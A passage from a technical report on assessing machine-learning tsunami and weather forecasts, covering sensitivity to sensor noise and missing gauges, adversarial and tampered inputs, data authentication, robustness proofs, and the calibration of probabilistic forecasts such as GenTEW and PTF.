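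This problem is more serious in weather models. Tiny differences between two starting states of the atmosphere grow until the forecasts have little in common, and ensembles rely on this growth to show how uncertain a forecast is. If a learned model dampens the differences, its ensemble members stay too close together, and forecasters may mistake their agreement for certainty. Good average scores do not rule this out, because they do not measure the spread. To check for it, a developer can run a physical model and the learned model from the same two almost identical states and compare how quickly each model's two forecasts diverge. The test should include both very small differences and differences the size of real measurement errors, because a model may respond correctly to one but not the other.

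A model can respond in the wrong direction to unfamiliar events, as FourCastNet did when it forecast that a storm stronger than any in its training data would weaken. The network of Makinoshima and colleagues could have shown very high similarity under noise partly because it was trained only on giant tsunamis, since such a network may forecast a giant tsunami whatever the noise. Its forecasts did change as more data arrived, so they depended on the input. Tests on smaller tsunamis would show whether the network responds enough to its input.

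### Making a model less sensitive to errors

The most direct remedy is to add noise to the training examples while leaving the correct answers unchanged. When the noise is small, this adds the term gᵀΣg to the average squared error that training minimizes. The network therefore learns to rely less on the readings that the noise affects most. However, it may also respond less to real waves and underestimate the largest ones.

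The noise used in training must have the right correlations between gauges. Independent noise tends to make a network rely evenly on many gauges, but the invented town's model already does that, with a sensitivity of 0.25 at every gauge. More training with independent noise could reduce the effect of a shared error only by making the model respond less to everything. Training with shared noise makes the model respond less when readings rise at all gauges at once, but a broad, dangerous tsunami can also raise the readings at many gauges together. The town would do better to remove the shared error before it reaches the model, for instance with a more accurate tide prediction.

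The equivalent remedy for missing gauges is sensor dropout. During training, the program randomly removes single gauges, groups of gauges, or all the gauges on a cable, and marks them as missing. The model learns to use the remaining gauges. It may become slightly less accurate when all gauges work, and it cannot recover a wave that only the missing gauges would have recorded.

This differs from ordinary dropout, which switches off units inside the network during training. Mulia and colleagues used ordinary dropout at a rate of 20 per cent, but ten failed stations could still reduce their network's accuracy to 70.7 per cent. They suggest training separate models for different subsets of stations. The invented town could have one model for all twenty gauges and one for each cable, but it would then have to test three models and the software that switches between them. *Attention-Based Reconstruction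 of Full-Field Tsunami Waves from Sparse Tsunameter Networks*, by contrast, starts from a sparse sensor network and reconstructs the waves over the whole area.

This 2024 work addresses settings where few gauges exist to begin with, so it is not evidence that a model built for a dense network will still work if most of that network is lost.

The third option is to clean the readings before they reach the model. Averaging over a minute removes most of the fast gauge noise but not drifts or steps, and it delays the data slightly. A learned denoiser can correct more complicated errors, but it may also remove part of a real wave that differs from the tsunamis it was trained on. Mulia and colleagues recommend automatic quality checks and expert judgement of the data, which can also discard real signals. For example, a check that rejects every gauge whose readings differ from those of its neighbours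 will sometimes reject the only gauge close to the source.

Any of these remedies produces a new model, so the developer needs to establish a new clean baseline and repeat all the noise tests, including the test for too little response.

### The invented town's noise sensitivity record

The one-page record below collects the results for the assessor. All its figures are invented, on the assumption that the clean forecasts are correct, each sensitivity is 0.25, and the software marks lost gauges as missing. "Missed" is the share of the 480 dangerous tsunamis that the model misses when the error is present, averaged over all draws or combinations.

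| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and use | Version 1; advises on evacuation when the forecast depth is 1 metre or more |
| Data used | Minutes 5 to 20 after the earthquake |
| Test set | 480 dangerous and 2,000 harmless simulated tsunamis |
| Clean baseline | No misses (upper limit 0.6%); no false alarms |
| Repetitions | 1,000 draws per tsunami for each random error; all 1,350 combinations of up to three lost gauges; each cable |
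| Requirement | At most 1% of dangerous tsunamis missed |

| Test | Average change in depth | Missed | False alarms | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauge noise, independent | 0.03 m | 0.5% | 0.1% | Missed a tsunami of 1.11 m |
| Fast drift | 0.01 m | 0.2% | Under 0.1% | Missed a tsunami of 1.03 m |
| Tide error of 0.02 m at all gauges | 0.10 m | 2.0% | 0.4% | 4.0% missed when the error lowers the readings |
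| False step at one or two gauges | 0.08 m | 1.5% | 0.3% | 6.0% missed when two gauges step down |
| Clock errors and short gaps | 0.01 m | 0.2% | Under 0.1% | Missed a tsunami of 1.04 m |
| One gauge lost | 0.01 m | 0.2% | Under 0.1% | 0.6% missed without gauge 14 |
| Two or three gauges lost | 0.03 m | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.9% missed without gauges 13, 14 and 15 |
| Far cable lost | 0.06 m | 1.3% | 0.2% | Missed a tsunami of 1.2 m |
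| Near cable lost | 0.35 m | 10% | 0.8% | Missed a tsunami of 1.9 m |
| All errors together, at their specified frequencies | 0.13 m | 2.5% | 0.5% | Missed a tsunami of 2.1 m |

| Conclusion | Entry |
|---|---|
| Response to larger waves | On average 96% of the simulator's change; lowest 80% |
| Result | Fails: 2.5% missed, against a limit of 1% |
| Main causes | The shared tide error, which is always present, and the loss of the near cable |
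| Required changes | Reduce the tide error to 0.005 m; use the fallback when the near cable is lost |
| Next step | Repeat all tests on new scenarios |

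## Testing worst-case and deliberately altered inputs

The invented town's developer has tested the model with a thousand random draws of noise for each tsunami. Random draws show what noise usually does, but they are very unlikely to include the combination of small errors that does the most harm. Someone who alters the data on purpose would look for that combination.

### Why random noise misses the worst case

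Suppose each of the town's twenty gauges may be wrong by up to 0.09 metres, three times the standard deviation of its noise. If all twenty read too low by the full amount, and each has a sensitivity of 0.25, the forecast falls by:

**20 × 0.25 × 0.09 = 0.45 metres**

This is about 13 times the spread of 0.034 metres that independent noise causes. A tsunami that will reach 1.3 metres is now forecast to reach 0.85 metres, so the town does not evacuate. The same errors would cause the system to miss every tsunami between 1 and 1.45 metres. If one in ten dangerous tsunamis reaches between 1 and 1.25 metres, as in the noise tests, and depths are evenly spread up to 1.45 metres, the system would miss about 18 per cent of dangerous tsunamis. With independent, normally distributed noise, the chance of such a large shift is less than one in 10⁴⁰, so no realistic number of random draws would produce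 one.

The gap between worst-case and random error widens as the number of gauges grows. Independent errors partly cancel, so their combined effect grows only with the square root of the number of gauges, while errors chosen to push the forecast in the same direction add up in full. If the forecast is equally sensitive to every gauge, the worst case is 13 times the random spread for 20 gauges and 37 times for 150. Averaging each gauge's readings over a minute does not help either, because an error that lasts the whole minute still moves the forecast by 0.45 metres.

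The worst pattern for the town's model is all the gauges reading low together. The worst pattern for a neural network is harder to identify, because raising some readings may lower the forecast and the effect of each reading changes from one tsunami to the next. The developer therefore needs a program that searches for the worst case, adjusting the readings step by step to make the forecast as wrong as possible while keeping each one within its limit. Researchers call the resulting inputs adversarial. A search can prove that a model fails, but if it finds no failure, a better search might still find one.

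The developer should search for worst-case inputs separately for each quantity the model forecasts. *Identifying Trustworthiness Challenges in Deep Learning Models for Continental-Scale Water Quality Prediction* (2025) tests water-quality models against outliers, random noise and adversarial changes. The adversarial changes degraded forecasts of nutrients more than forecasts of substances from weathering rock. Such changes could likewise affect a tsunami model's forecasts of arrival time more than its forecasts of depth.

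### Fabricated and hidden weather

*Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, 2025) describes such a search on GenCast, a learned weather model from Google that produces ensembles. GenCast's input is an estimate of the current weather, with more than 5 million values on a grid of 65,160 points. For each of 100 large towns and cities, the team picked a random date in 2022 and looked for small changes to the input that would make GenCast forecast extreme wind, heat or rain there two days later.

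The team measured these changes against the background error, the normal uncertainty in the short-range forecast used to estimate the current weather. The changes could increase this error by at most 0.25 per cent, a limit the team based on the influence of a single satellite. On average, an increase of about 0.08 per cent was enough to produce a forecast of extreme wind or heat, and less than 0.05 per cent was enough for extreme rain. At the full 0.25 per cent, forecast wind speed rose by 30.7 metres per second, temperature by 24.6 °C and 12-hour rainfall by 221 millimetres. These are averages, so they do not show how many attempts failed.

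The paper's abstract describes the attack as changing less than 0.1 per cent of the measurements, which is easy to misread as a limit on how many values could be altered. The limit applied to the size of the changes, and the search could alter values all over the globe.

The team also suppressed forecasts of real events, starting two and a half days before each event's peak. They removed Cyclone Amphan's heavy rain in 2020 and the 2006 European heatwave from the forecasts, and moved Hurricane Katrina's forecast 2005 landfall away from New Orleans. These cases show that the method can hide a real disaster as well as create a false one, though three selected events do not give a success rate. The altered Amphan forecast looked plausible, with the storm losing its rain over the sea. The altered heatwave forecast put temperatures around the North Sea at only 5 to 10 °C, which a forecaster would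 probably have questioned.

Imgrund and colleagues checked whether a centre could detect the changes with a statistical test for extra noise in the input, assuming that the centre knew the normal noise exactly. The test detected about 3 per cent of the wind and temperature attacks and 0.2 per cent of the rain attacks, but it usually detected more than 95 per cent of the changes made with two older search methods. The team tried only this one test, which measures the amount of noise and ignores its pattern, so the evidence is too narrow to support their conclusion that statistical detection is not a workable defence.

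In *Forecasting Fails*, Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a search to find input changes that made FourCastNet's 24-hour forecast resemble the weather expected five days ahead. Random noise in the input hardly changes the model's average forecast. They then ran one test that allowed changes only to the temperature near the ground and another that allowed changes only to an area over South America. The total size of the changes was 0.565 times that of the random noise in the temperature test and 0.105 times in the regional test.

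These ratios understate the changes, because the random noise covered 20 variables across the whole globe while the temperature search altered only one. Compared value by value, the temperature search's changes were about 2.5 times as large as the noise (0.565 × √20). If the regional search also altered only temperature, its changes were about twice as large as the noise. The study therefore shows that a chosen pattern can do what random noise does not, but not that a centre would overlook the change. It reports no success rate or detection test, and the regional search only partly reached its target.

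### What an attacker would need

Both teams had the complete model, including its fitted parameters, and wrote their changes directly into its input. Many leading weather models are public, so an attacker could easily get one. If a centre keeps its model secret, an attacker may have to try many inputs and observe the outputs. Imgrund and colleagues estimate that 1,000 trials would take about 500 days with a model that runs every 12 hours. An attacker could also build an approximate copy from the centre's forecasts, but this would be slow. Secrecy makes an attack harder, but a single leaked file can expose the model, so the centre still needs the worst-case test.

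Changing the input is harder. Weather centres check each observation against earlier ones, nearby ones and the expected value. These checks are designed to catch natural faults, so they would remove crude changes but could let small ones through. The centres then combine the observations with a short-range forecast to estimate the current weather, a step called data assimilation. Neither team altered raw observations, so their studies do not show that someone who controlled one satellite could produce the required pattern after assimilation had mixed its data with data from about a hundred others. The attacker would also have to keep making the changes as new forecasts replaced old ones.

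Learned tsunami models often use gauge records without the protection of an assimilation step, as the networks of Mulia and colleagues and of Oishi and colleagues do. Anyone who can alter the records on their way to the centre can therefore alter the model's input. But an attacker cannot know when an earthquake will happen or what the wave will look like, and would have only minutes to calculate a subtle change. Crude tampering, such as blocking the data, is probably a more likely threat to a tsunami centre.

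### Whether physical models are equally exposed

Physical weather models also amplify some small changes in the starting weather far more than others, so part of the weakness comes from the atmosphere itself. Forecasters have long searched physical models for the small starting errors that grow fastest, and the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has used patterns of these errors to build its ensemble since the 1990s. The two adversarial studies tested only learned models, so their results do not show whether learned or physical models are more vulnerable.

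Tests with missing data allow a more direct comparison of physical and learned models. For *Technical Memorandum 937* (2026), ECMWF withheld one group of observations at a time, then ran both models from the same starting estimates over two three-month periods. Both models' forecasts got worse, and the learned model's usually worsened more. For winds high over the tropics, its percentage increase in error was at least twice the physical model's when any one of three of the four groups was withheld. But the learned model lost at most about six hours of forecast skill at five days, which is less than its normal lead over the physical model of half a day to a day and a half.

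Learned models can also perform badly on input that is merely unfamiliar. When ECMWF tested an upgrade to the system that prepares the starting estimates, the learned model's forecasts became significantly worse, even though the new estimates were more accurate. The centre had to train the model further on the new estimates. Another ECMWF model learns from observations without a physical system in between. When observations were missing, an early version's forecasts deteriorated up to about a hundred times as much as those of the physical model. A tsunami model that takes raw readings could have a similar weakness, although missing data are not the same as altered data.

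Comparing a learned model's forecast with a physical model's offers some protection, but only if the centre does it for every forecast. If staff run the physical model only when the learned model forecasts something extreme, they will never check a forecast that an attacker has altered to hide a hazard. The two models also need different data, because false readings from shared gauges would distort both forecasts.

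### Interference with real sensors

People already interfere with signals that warning systems use. *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference Jamming and Spoofing* (2026), from CANSO, the association of air traffic control providers, describes a rapid rise in deliberate interference since late 2023. Jamming blocks the satellite signal, while spoofing replaces it with a false one. For *The Impact of GPS Interference in the Middle East* (2024), Ieropoulos tracked weather balloons by radio and found a cluster, beginning on 18 November 2023, whose false positions made them seem to come from Beirut. He warns that such errors undermine weather forecasts, but he did not measure the effect.

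Tsunami centres use navigation satellites to track buoys and land movement, and sensor networks often get their time from the same satellites. *Empirical Evaluation of GNSS Timing Spoofing and Detection Using Machine Learning* (2025) analyses data from a 2024 interference trial. False signals needed less transmitter power to corrupt a receiver's position than to corrupt its clock, so a wrong position could give early warning of a wrong time. The traditional check on signal strength proved unreliable. A fixed station's position is easy to check, because an earthquake may move the station by metres but not by kilometres.

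After a security incident at one of their seismic stations, researchers at the National Observatory of Athens tested their own equipment by attacking it. According to the Seismological Society of America's *Tests Reveal Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities of Common Seismological Equipment* (2021), they found unencrypted data and weak login procedures, obtained passwords for some devices and disabled devices. They also intercepted data sent through SeedLink, a transmission service that many seismologists use. In a later laboratory experiment, they altered the waveforms in transit, which could create or conceal an earthquake alert.

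There is less evidence of real intrusions. In July 2023, the authorities in Wuhan, China, reported malware in the city's seismic stations. Police said it allowed hackers to control the equipment and steal data, according to the South China Morning Post. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs repeated the claim that a foreign government was behind it in *Spokesperson's Remarks on Hacker Group With Overseas Government Background* (2023). But The Record's *China accuses U.S. of hacking earthquake monitoring equipment* notes that the newspaper report accusing the United States gave no technical evidence. Arif and colleagues describe a 2014 cyberattack on the American agency NOAA that temporarily disrupted its satellite images.

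None of these accounts describes altered data causing or suppressing a public warning. They show that outsiders can reach sensors and data links, but they do not give a frequency that a centre could use in its reliability calculation.

### Proving a limit on the forecast

A formal robustness bound, the kind of proof covered by the ISO/IEC 24029 series, holds for every input in a stated range, which a search cannot guarantee. The simplest method gives each input a range, then calculates, layer by layer, the lowest and highest value that each number in the network could take. If the lowest possible forecast is above 1 metre, no input error within the range can cancel the warning.

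The calculated limits are often far too wide, because this method ignores how values in the network depend on each other. Suppose one reading has an error x of up to 0.09 metres in either direction. One layer of the network copies x, and the next subtracts 0.9 times the copy from the original. The real effect is 0.1x, or at most 0.009 metres. But the method treats the original and the copy as if they could be at opposite extremes, so it gives 0.09 + 0.081 = 0.171 metres, which is 19 times the true maximum. In a large network, this excess can grow from layer to layer until almost any forecast falls within the limits.

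The search and the proof are therefore most useful together. If the invented town replaced its model with a larger neural network, the results might look like this:

| True depth | Lowest forecast found by the search | Lowest forecast allowed by the proof | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 m | 0.85 m | 0.1 m | Errors within the range can cancel the warning |
| 2 m | 1.5 m | 0.6 m | Unknown |
| 4 m | 3.4 m | 1.8 m | No error within the range can cancel the warning |

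Developers can tighten the proof by keeping track of how the numbers are related or by dividing the input range into smaller parts. The second method quickly takes a lot of computation, because halving the range of each of twenty readings produces about a million combinations, and halving the ranges for 150 stations produces more than 10⁴⁵. GenCast has millions of inputs and refines each step of its forecast 40 times, starting from random noise. Imgrund and colleagues write that weather models with proven robustness are not yet available. A small tsunami model with twenty inputs is much better suited to this kind of proof.

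Even an exact bound would not solve the invented town's problem. If every gauge reads 0.09 metres too low, the readings may be identical to those from a smaller tsunami, in which case no model that uses only these gauges can tell the two apart. A model that ignored a 0.09-metre difference would also respond too little to real waves. The town needs other evidence, such as a different type of instrument, or a way to keep false readings from reaching the model.

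### What an assessor should ask for

The assessor should ask for a worst-case search on every test tsunami, for both misses and false alarms. The search should include every error inside the declared input range, not just gauge noise. In the invented town, gauge noise can lower the forecast by 0.45 metres, false steps of 0.3 metres at two gauges by another 0.15, and a tide error of 0.02 metres at all gauges by another 0.10. Together these errors could hide a tsunami of almost 1.7 metres, even without drift or lost gauges. Nobody knows how often someone will tamper with the data, so the town cannot count such cases towards its 1 per cent limit on misses. It needs a separate rule. The present model would fail one under which no combination of permitted errors may hide a tsunami of 1.5 metres or more, for example.

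The assessor should also ask how far one sensor can move the forecast. In the town's model, a single gauge that reads 1.2 metres too low cancels the warning for a 1.3-metre tsunami. The software could prevent this by estimating each reading from the other gauges and limiting how far the real reading may differ from the estimate. A limit of 0.2 metres would reduce one faulty gauge's effect on the forecast to 0.05 metres. Like any check against neighbouring gauges, this limit can suppress a real wave. Since a missed tsunami costs the town 50 times as much as an evacuation, the software could apply the limit only to readings that lower the forecast. It also needs a limit for each cable, because an intruder where the cable comes ashore could alter the readings from all ten gauges at once.

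Finally, the assessor should check that the centre can authenticate its data. Each station can attach a digital signature, a code calculated from the data and a secret key. If anyone changes the data on the way, the code no longer matches. The signed data must include the time, or an intruder could resend yesterday's readings of a calm sea with a valid signature. Route Fifty's *Sensors That Track Earthquakes Are Hackable, Researchers Find* (2021) reports that the organisation monitoring the nuclear test ban sends its seismic data over encrypted links, while academic networks may not. A centre that uses data from several networks should ask each one how it protects its data.

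A signature does not help if the signal is false when it reaches the sensor, because a spoofed receiver will sign a false position. Europe's Galileo satellites let receivers authenticate the navigation message, and *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing Situational Awareness Maps* describes how national monitoring services can use this alongside permanent reference stations. The centre must also decide what to do with data that fail the signature check. If the software rejects them, an expired key could cut off data from all twenty gauges on the day of an earthquake. The town should therefore rehearse for an expired key just as it would for a broken cable, including the switch to the fallback.

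## Checking forecast probabilities and choosing the warning threshold

Even when every gauge works and nobody has altered the data, the invented town's forecast will have some error. A flood map with a single line doesn't show this error. Suppose a house stands just outside the line, 10 centimetres above the predicted water level. If the forecast errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 15 centimetres, the house has a 25 per cent chance of flooding, but the map shows it as dry. Oishi and colleagues warn that people just outside such a line may wrongly think they are safe. They say this is why current warnings mostly give the wave height at the coast rather than the flooding on land.

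A probabilistic forecast gives each place a chance of flooding. It has to be calibrated, meaning that places given a 10 per cent chance flood about one time in ten. It also has to distinguish dangerous events from harmless ones. Suppose about one in fifty offshore earthquakes near a town causes a dangerous tsunami. A warning centre that announced a 2 per cent chance after every earthquake would be well calibrated over the years, but its forecasts would be useless because they would not show which earthquakes were dangerous.

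### Measuring calibration

To draw a reliability diagram, a tester groups the forecasts by probability and plots the forecast probability against how often the event followed in each group. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. If a model gives a 2 per cent chance of a dangerous tsunami on 1,000 occasions and one follows on 60 of them, the observed frequency is 6 per cent, three times the forecast probability.

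The town's decision depends on probabilities of around 2 per cent, and this end of the diagram needs the most data. If a perfectly calibrated model issues only 100 forecasts of 2 per cent, there is a 13 per cent chance that no tsunami follows any of them and a 5 per cent chance that tsunamis follow five or more. The thousands of points on a flood map add little information, because neighbouring points flood together in the same tsunami.

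The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) measures how close a whole forecast distribution is to what happened. Let F(x) be the forecast probability that the depth is x or less. The score is the squared difference between F(x) and the correct answer (0 below the true depth, 1 above it), added up over all depths. For an ensemble, this becomes:

**CRPS = average distance from the forecasts to the true value − half the average distance between two forecasts**

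Suppose three forecasts are 0.8, 1.0 and 1.5 metres and the water reaches 1.2 metres. Their average error is 0.30 metres, and they are on average 0.47 metres apart. The score is the average error minus half the average distance between forecasts, or 0.30 − 0.23 = 0.07 metres. Lower scores are better. If all three forecasts had been 0.9 metres, the average error would be the same, but the score would be 0.30 metres because the forecasts would have no spread. The score depends on both accuracy and how well the spread reflects the uncertainty, so it does not show which of them a model lacks.

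The spread-skill ratio checks only whether the ensemble is wide enough. It divides the ensemble's spread by the typical (root mean square) error of its average. If the spread is 0.15 metres and the typical error is 0.30 metres, the ratio is 0.5 and the ensemble is overconfident. If the errors are normally distributed, an event to which this ensemble gives a 2 per cent chance would happen about 15 per cent of the time.

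A ratio of 1 is necessary for calibration but does not prove it. If the spread is 0.1 metres and the error 0.2 metres in half of the events, and the spread is 0.2 metres and the error 0.1 metres in the rest, the ratio is 1 even though the ensemble's spread is too small or too large in every event.

### GenTEW's design and results

GenTEW is a diffusion model adapted from Stable Diffusion, a public image generator. It represents the flood map of Sendai's coast as an image of 512 by 512 cells, each 15 metres wide. The model starts from random noise and removes it in 50 steps, guided by offshore wave records, until a flood map remains. Different starting noise gives a different map. Producing 51 maps takes about 38 seconds on one graphics processor.

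Oishi and colleagues simulated 2,000 earthquakes and discarded seven whose calculations became unstable. They used 1,613 of the remaining 1,993 for training, 180 for tuning and 200 for testing. They trained separate models for ten moments between 2.5 and 50 minutes after the earthquake.

They also compared three variants to find out where the ensemble's spread should come from. GenTEW-Diffusion varies the starting noise and adds only small sensor errors to the input. GenTEW-Perturbed keeps the starting noise fixed and relies on artificial changes to the input. The full GenTEW combines both methods. The table shows the typical error in flood depth and the spread-skill ratio for the tuning events, with the dense seabed network:

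| Minutes after the earthquake | GenTEW | GenTEW-Diffusion | GenTEW-Perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1.86 m / 0.91 | 2.13 m / 0.54 | 1.95 m / 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.70 m / 1.15 | 0.70 m / 1.15 | 0.84 m / 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.53 m / 1.03 | 0.54 m / 0.66 | 0.69 m / 1.00 |
| 20 | 0.54 m / 1.06 | 0.56 m / 0.55 | 0.59 m / 1.06 |
| 30 | 0.45 m / 1.00 | 0.48 m / 0.54 | 0.52 m / 1.10 |

The team tuned the noise in GenTEW and GenTEW-Perturbed on some of these events, so the 200 test events are better evidence. GenTEW's ratio stayed near 1 on those too, while GenTEW-Diffusion was overconfident. GenTEW also had the best CRPS of the three. Its forecasts improved sharply at ten minutes, which is about how long the wave takes to travel from one seabed station to the next.

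With 25 minutes of the real buoy records from 2011, GenTEW gave these chances of at least 2 metres of water at four elementary schools:

| School | Stated chance | Maps out of 51 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nakano | 98% | 50 | Severe damage |
| Arahama | 86% | 44 | Severe damage |
| Higashi-Rokugo | 59% | 30 | Severe damage |
| Okada | 14% | 7 | No severe flooding |

The order is right, and the figures were available more than half an hour before the wave reached the coast. A flood line drawn at 50 per cent would, on its own, have made Okada look safe, but its 14 per cent chance of flooding meant it was in real danger. Four schools in one tsunami are too few to show whether the probabilities are calibrated. The stated chances add up to 2.6 badly flooded schools and there were three, but many badly calibrated models would also have given a total close to three.

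Oishi and colleagues also calculated a chance of collapse for buildings. It averaged 44.6 per cent in areas where the tsunami destroyed buildings completely and 26.0 per cent where the damage was moderate to large. For each depth, they multiplied the chance of at least that much water by the chance that a building collapses at that depth, and took the largest product. The result is lower than the chance of collapse that the ensemble implies. Suppose half of the ensemble's maps show 2 metres, at which 50 per cent of buildings collapse, and half show 4 metres, at which 90 per cent do. The chance of collapse is 70 per cent, but the largest product is only 50 per cent.

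### What GenTEW's scores leave out

All three scores for GenTEW (the typical error, the CRPS and the spread-skill ratio) include only the places that flooded in the simulation. Oishi and colleagues chose this to prioritise missed floods, but a version that also predicted 2 metres of water on every dry street would get the same scores. The ratio near 1 is therefore no evidence about the places where a false alarm can occur, or about whether a stated 14 per cent is right for places like Okada. A reliability diagram would have covered both, but the team did not publish one.

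False alarms do count in the team's measure of relative economic value. This compares the expected expense of acting on the forecast with that of acting on simpler information:

**value = (expense with baseline − expense with forecast) / (expense with baseline − expense with perfect forecast)**

A perfect forecast has a value of 1, and one no better than the baseline has a value of 0. The team treated a place as flooded if GenTEW gave it at least a 50 per cent chance of flooding, whatever the costs. But under the cost-loss rule, the invented town should act at any probability above 2 per cent. The fixed cut-off therefore understates what GenTEW could achieve where lives are at stake.

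The baseline has the opposite effect. It is the average map of the training events, also cut at 50 per cent, so it never gives a warning for a place that floods in one event out of ten. With an evacuation costing 2 million dollars and a loss of 100 million, someone without any forecast would do much better to evacuate every time. The invented figures below are for 1,000 occasions, on 100 of which the place floods:

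| Cut-off | Floods missed | False alarms | Expense | Value compared with never evacuating | Value compared with always evacuating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 5 | $1,190 million | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| 2% | 1 | 150 | $598 million | 0.96 | 0.78 |

The lower cut-off causes thirty times as many false alarms but still halves the expense. An assessor should ask for the model's value at the cut-off the town will use, compared with the town's best option without the model.

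At 2.5 minutes with the dense network, the ensemble was too narrow even with the strongest artificial noise, and the ratio was only 0.91. With the coastal buoys alone, the ratio was 0.81. These probabilities are therefore somewhat overconfident at the time when a town near the earthquake most needs them.

GenTEW's early probabilities also depend on how often each size of earthquake appears in training. The team chose events so that all magnitudes were about equally common, which gives the model enough large tsunamis to learn from, but large earthquakes are much rarer than small ones in nature. Suppose that after 2.5 minutes, the data fit a harmless and a dangerous tsunami equally well. A model trained on equal numbers of each would give the dangerous one a 50 per cent chance. If dangerous tsunamis are actually ten times rarer, the correct probability is about 9 per cent. The overestimate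 shrinks as the waves reach more gauges. Overestimating is the safer error, but a town that uses a 2 per cent threshold needs to know about it.

An ensemble of 51 maps is also too small for such a threshold, because a single map already represents 2 per cent. If the true chance of the event is 2 per cent, there is a 36 per cent probability that none of the maps shows it. A thousand maps would solve this but would take about 12 minutes on one processor, so the centre would need several processors.

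### Probabilities from weighted scenarios

Probabilistic Tsunami Forecasting (PTF), which Italy's warning centre adopted in October 2026, gets its probabilities from simulated physics. Selva, Lorito and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic tsunami forecasting for early warning*, describe how it works. The software takes the first estimates of the earthquake's location and magnitude, with their uncertainties, and selects all stored scenarios that could match. For a magnitude 6.8 earthquake off Algeria in 2003, there were about 15,000. Each scenario gets a weight according to how well it fits the estimates. Nobody knows the direction of the fault movement in the first minutes, so the software takes the likely directions from a long-term study of the region's earthquakes. The chance that the wave exceeds a height x is then:

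**P(wave > x) = sum over all scenarios of (weight × chance that this scenario's wave exceeds x)**

Suppose there are three scenarios, with weights of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and their chances of producing a wave above 1 metre are 1, 10 and 60 per cent. The overall chance of such a wave is 0.007 + 0.025 + 0.030, or about 6 per cent. Almost half of this comes from the least likely scenario, which a centre would ignore if it used only the best match.

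The probability within each scenario allows for errors in the simulation. Selva and colleagues assume that about two thirds of real waves are within a factor of 2.7 of the simulated height. They chose this wide margin by judgement, based on earlier work, rather than by fitting it to these events.

The authorities decide in advance how cautious to be by choosing a percentile of the forecast wave height. A centre that warns when the 98th percentile is above 1 metre is warning whenever the chance of exceeding 1 metre is more than 2 per cent. Selva and colleagues tested several percentiles on 13 earthquakes, including every one that had triggered a message from the Italian centre since 2015. They compared the alert level at each measuring point with the level that the observed wave called for:

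| Method | Level too low | Level too high |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matrix (table of magnitude and distance) | About 3% | About 55% |
| Highest wave from a set of matching scenarios | About 3% | About 55% |
| Single best-matching scenario | 11% | About 3% |
| PTF, median | 14% | Under 1% |
| PTF, 99th percentile | Under 1% | 53% |

At its most cautious, PTF raised about as many false alarms as the decision matrix it has now replaced, so its advantage is less in accuracy than in letting the authorities choose the balance between misses and false alarms. They can see how many more false alarms a lower rate of misses would bring. PTF is also less sensitive to small changes in the magnitude estimate. After the 2020 earthquake near Samos, the estimates varied around 7.0, a cutoff in the decision matrix. Crossing it would have increased the number of coastal points under alert from 297 to 1,107,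 while the PTF forecast would hardly have changed.

The evidence for PTF's calibration is limited. Only six of the 13 earthquakes raised a measurable tsunami, and even no misses in six tsunamis would leave an upper limit of 39 per cent on the miss rate. PTF passed the team's statistical tests, including two on earthquakes that happened after the system was complete. But the main test rejects a forecast only if the observations lie far out in the forecast's tails, so a very wide forecast passes easily. The researchers call for more testing worldwide. Tonini, Volpe and colleagues have since extended the method beyond the Mediterranean and applied a prototype to the 2010 Chilean and 2011 Japanese tsunamis (*Probabilistic tsunami forecasting for earthquakes at global scale*, 2026).

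PTF can also update its forecast as new data arrive. *Dynamic management of uncertainty in rapid tsunami forecasting* describes how the software changes the scenario weights without running new simulations. In the three-scenario example, suppose a gauge reading is five times as likely under the third scenario as under either of the others. The third scenario's weight rises from 0.05 to 0.21, and the chance of a wave above 1 metre rises from 6 to 15 per cent. In tests on the 2010 Chilean earthquake and several Mediterranean cases, wave measurements near the source reduced the uncertainty more than better information about the fault did. Changing the weights cannot correct the forecast if the set has no scenario similar to the actual earthquake.

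Other physics-based methods start from the wave records, as GenTEW does. In *Real-time probabilistic tsunami forecasting in Cascadia from sparse offshore pressure observations*, Henneking, Kutschera and colleagues (2026) calculate how the seabed moved off the American north-west coast, then use that movement to forecast wave heights, with a range that should contain the true height 95 per cent of the time. Their equations are linear, so supercomputers can do almost all of the computation in advance, and a laptop can then produce the forecast in less than a second. In tests on two simulated earthquakes with 175 hypothetical seabed sensors, the errors were 22.1 and 19.6 per cent. Two events are too few to check whether the range contains the true height 95 per cent of the time. The "true" waves also came from the same wave equations as the forecasts, so the test could not reveal errors in those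 equations. Coffing and colleagues fit the starting state of their simplified physical model to sensor readings, which gives a range of wave heights and arrival times from far fewer full simulations.

None of these studies compares a learned ensemble with PTF on the same tsunamis. PTF can estimate the probability of a given wave height at the coast before any gauge has recorded the tsunami, whereas GenTEW forecasts flooding on land but needs wave records. An analyst who doubts a PTF probability can look up the scenarios it came from. GenTEW's probabilities can't be traced in this way, so a centre has to rely more on tests of their calibration.

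### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction adds a safety margin to any model's forecasts, based on the model's past errors. The developer runs the finished model on a set of calibration events not used in training, and lists how far each forecast fell below the real depth, from smallest to largest. To get an upper limit that the real depth exceeds at most 2 per cent of the time, the developer takes the error at position (n + 1) × 0.98, where n is the number of events. With 99 events this is position 98, the second-largest underestimate. If that error was 0.31 metres, the upper limit for a forecast of 0.8 metres is 1.11 metres, so the town evacuates.

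The guarantee holds if the new event and the calibration events are exchangeable, meaning that any of them could equally well have come last. The new event's error is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking. The method does not require normally distributed errors or even a good model, although a poor model results in a larger margin.

*Extreme Conformal Prediction* (2025) explains that the 2 per cent is an average in two senses. First, a different calibration set would give a different margin, and the guarantee applies to the average over all such sets. With 99 events, there is about a 4 per cent chance that the real depth will exceed the limit more than 5 per cent of the time. Second, the guarantee applies to all events together, so it may not hold for each kind. If one dangerous tsunami in ten comes from an outer-rise fault, the limit could fail in a fifth of those and never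 in the others, and the overall rate would still be 2 per cent. For flood risk, the same paper improves the method with extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a record.

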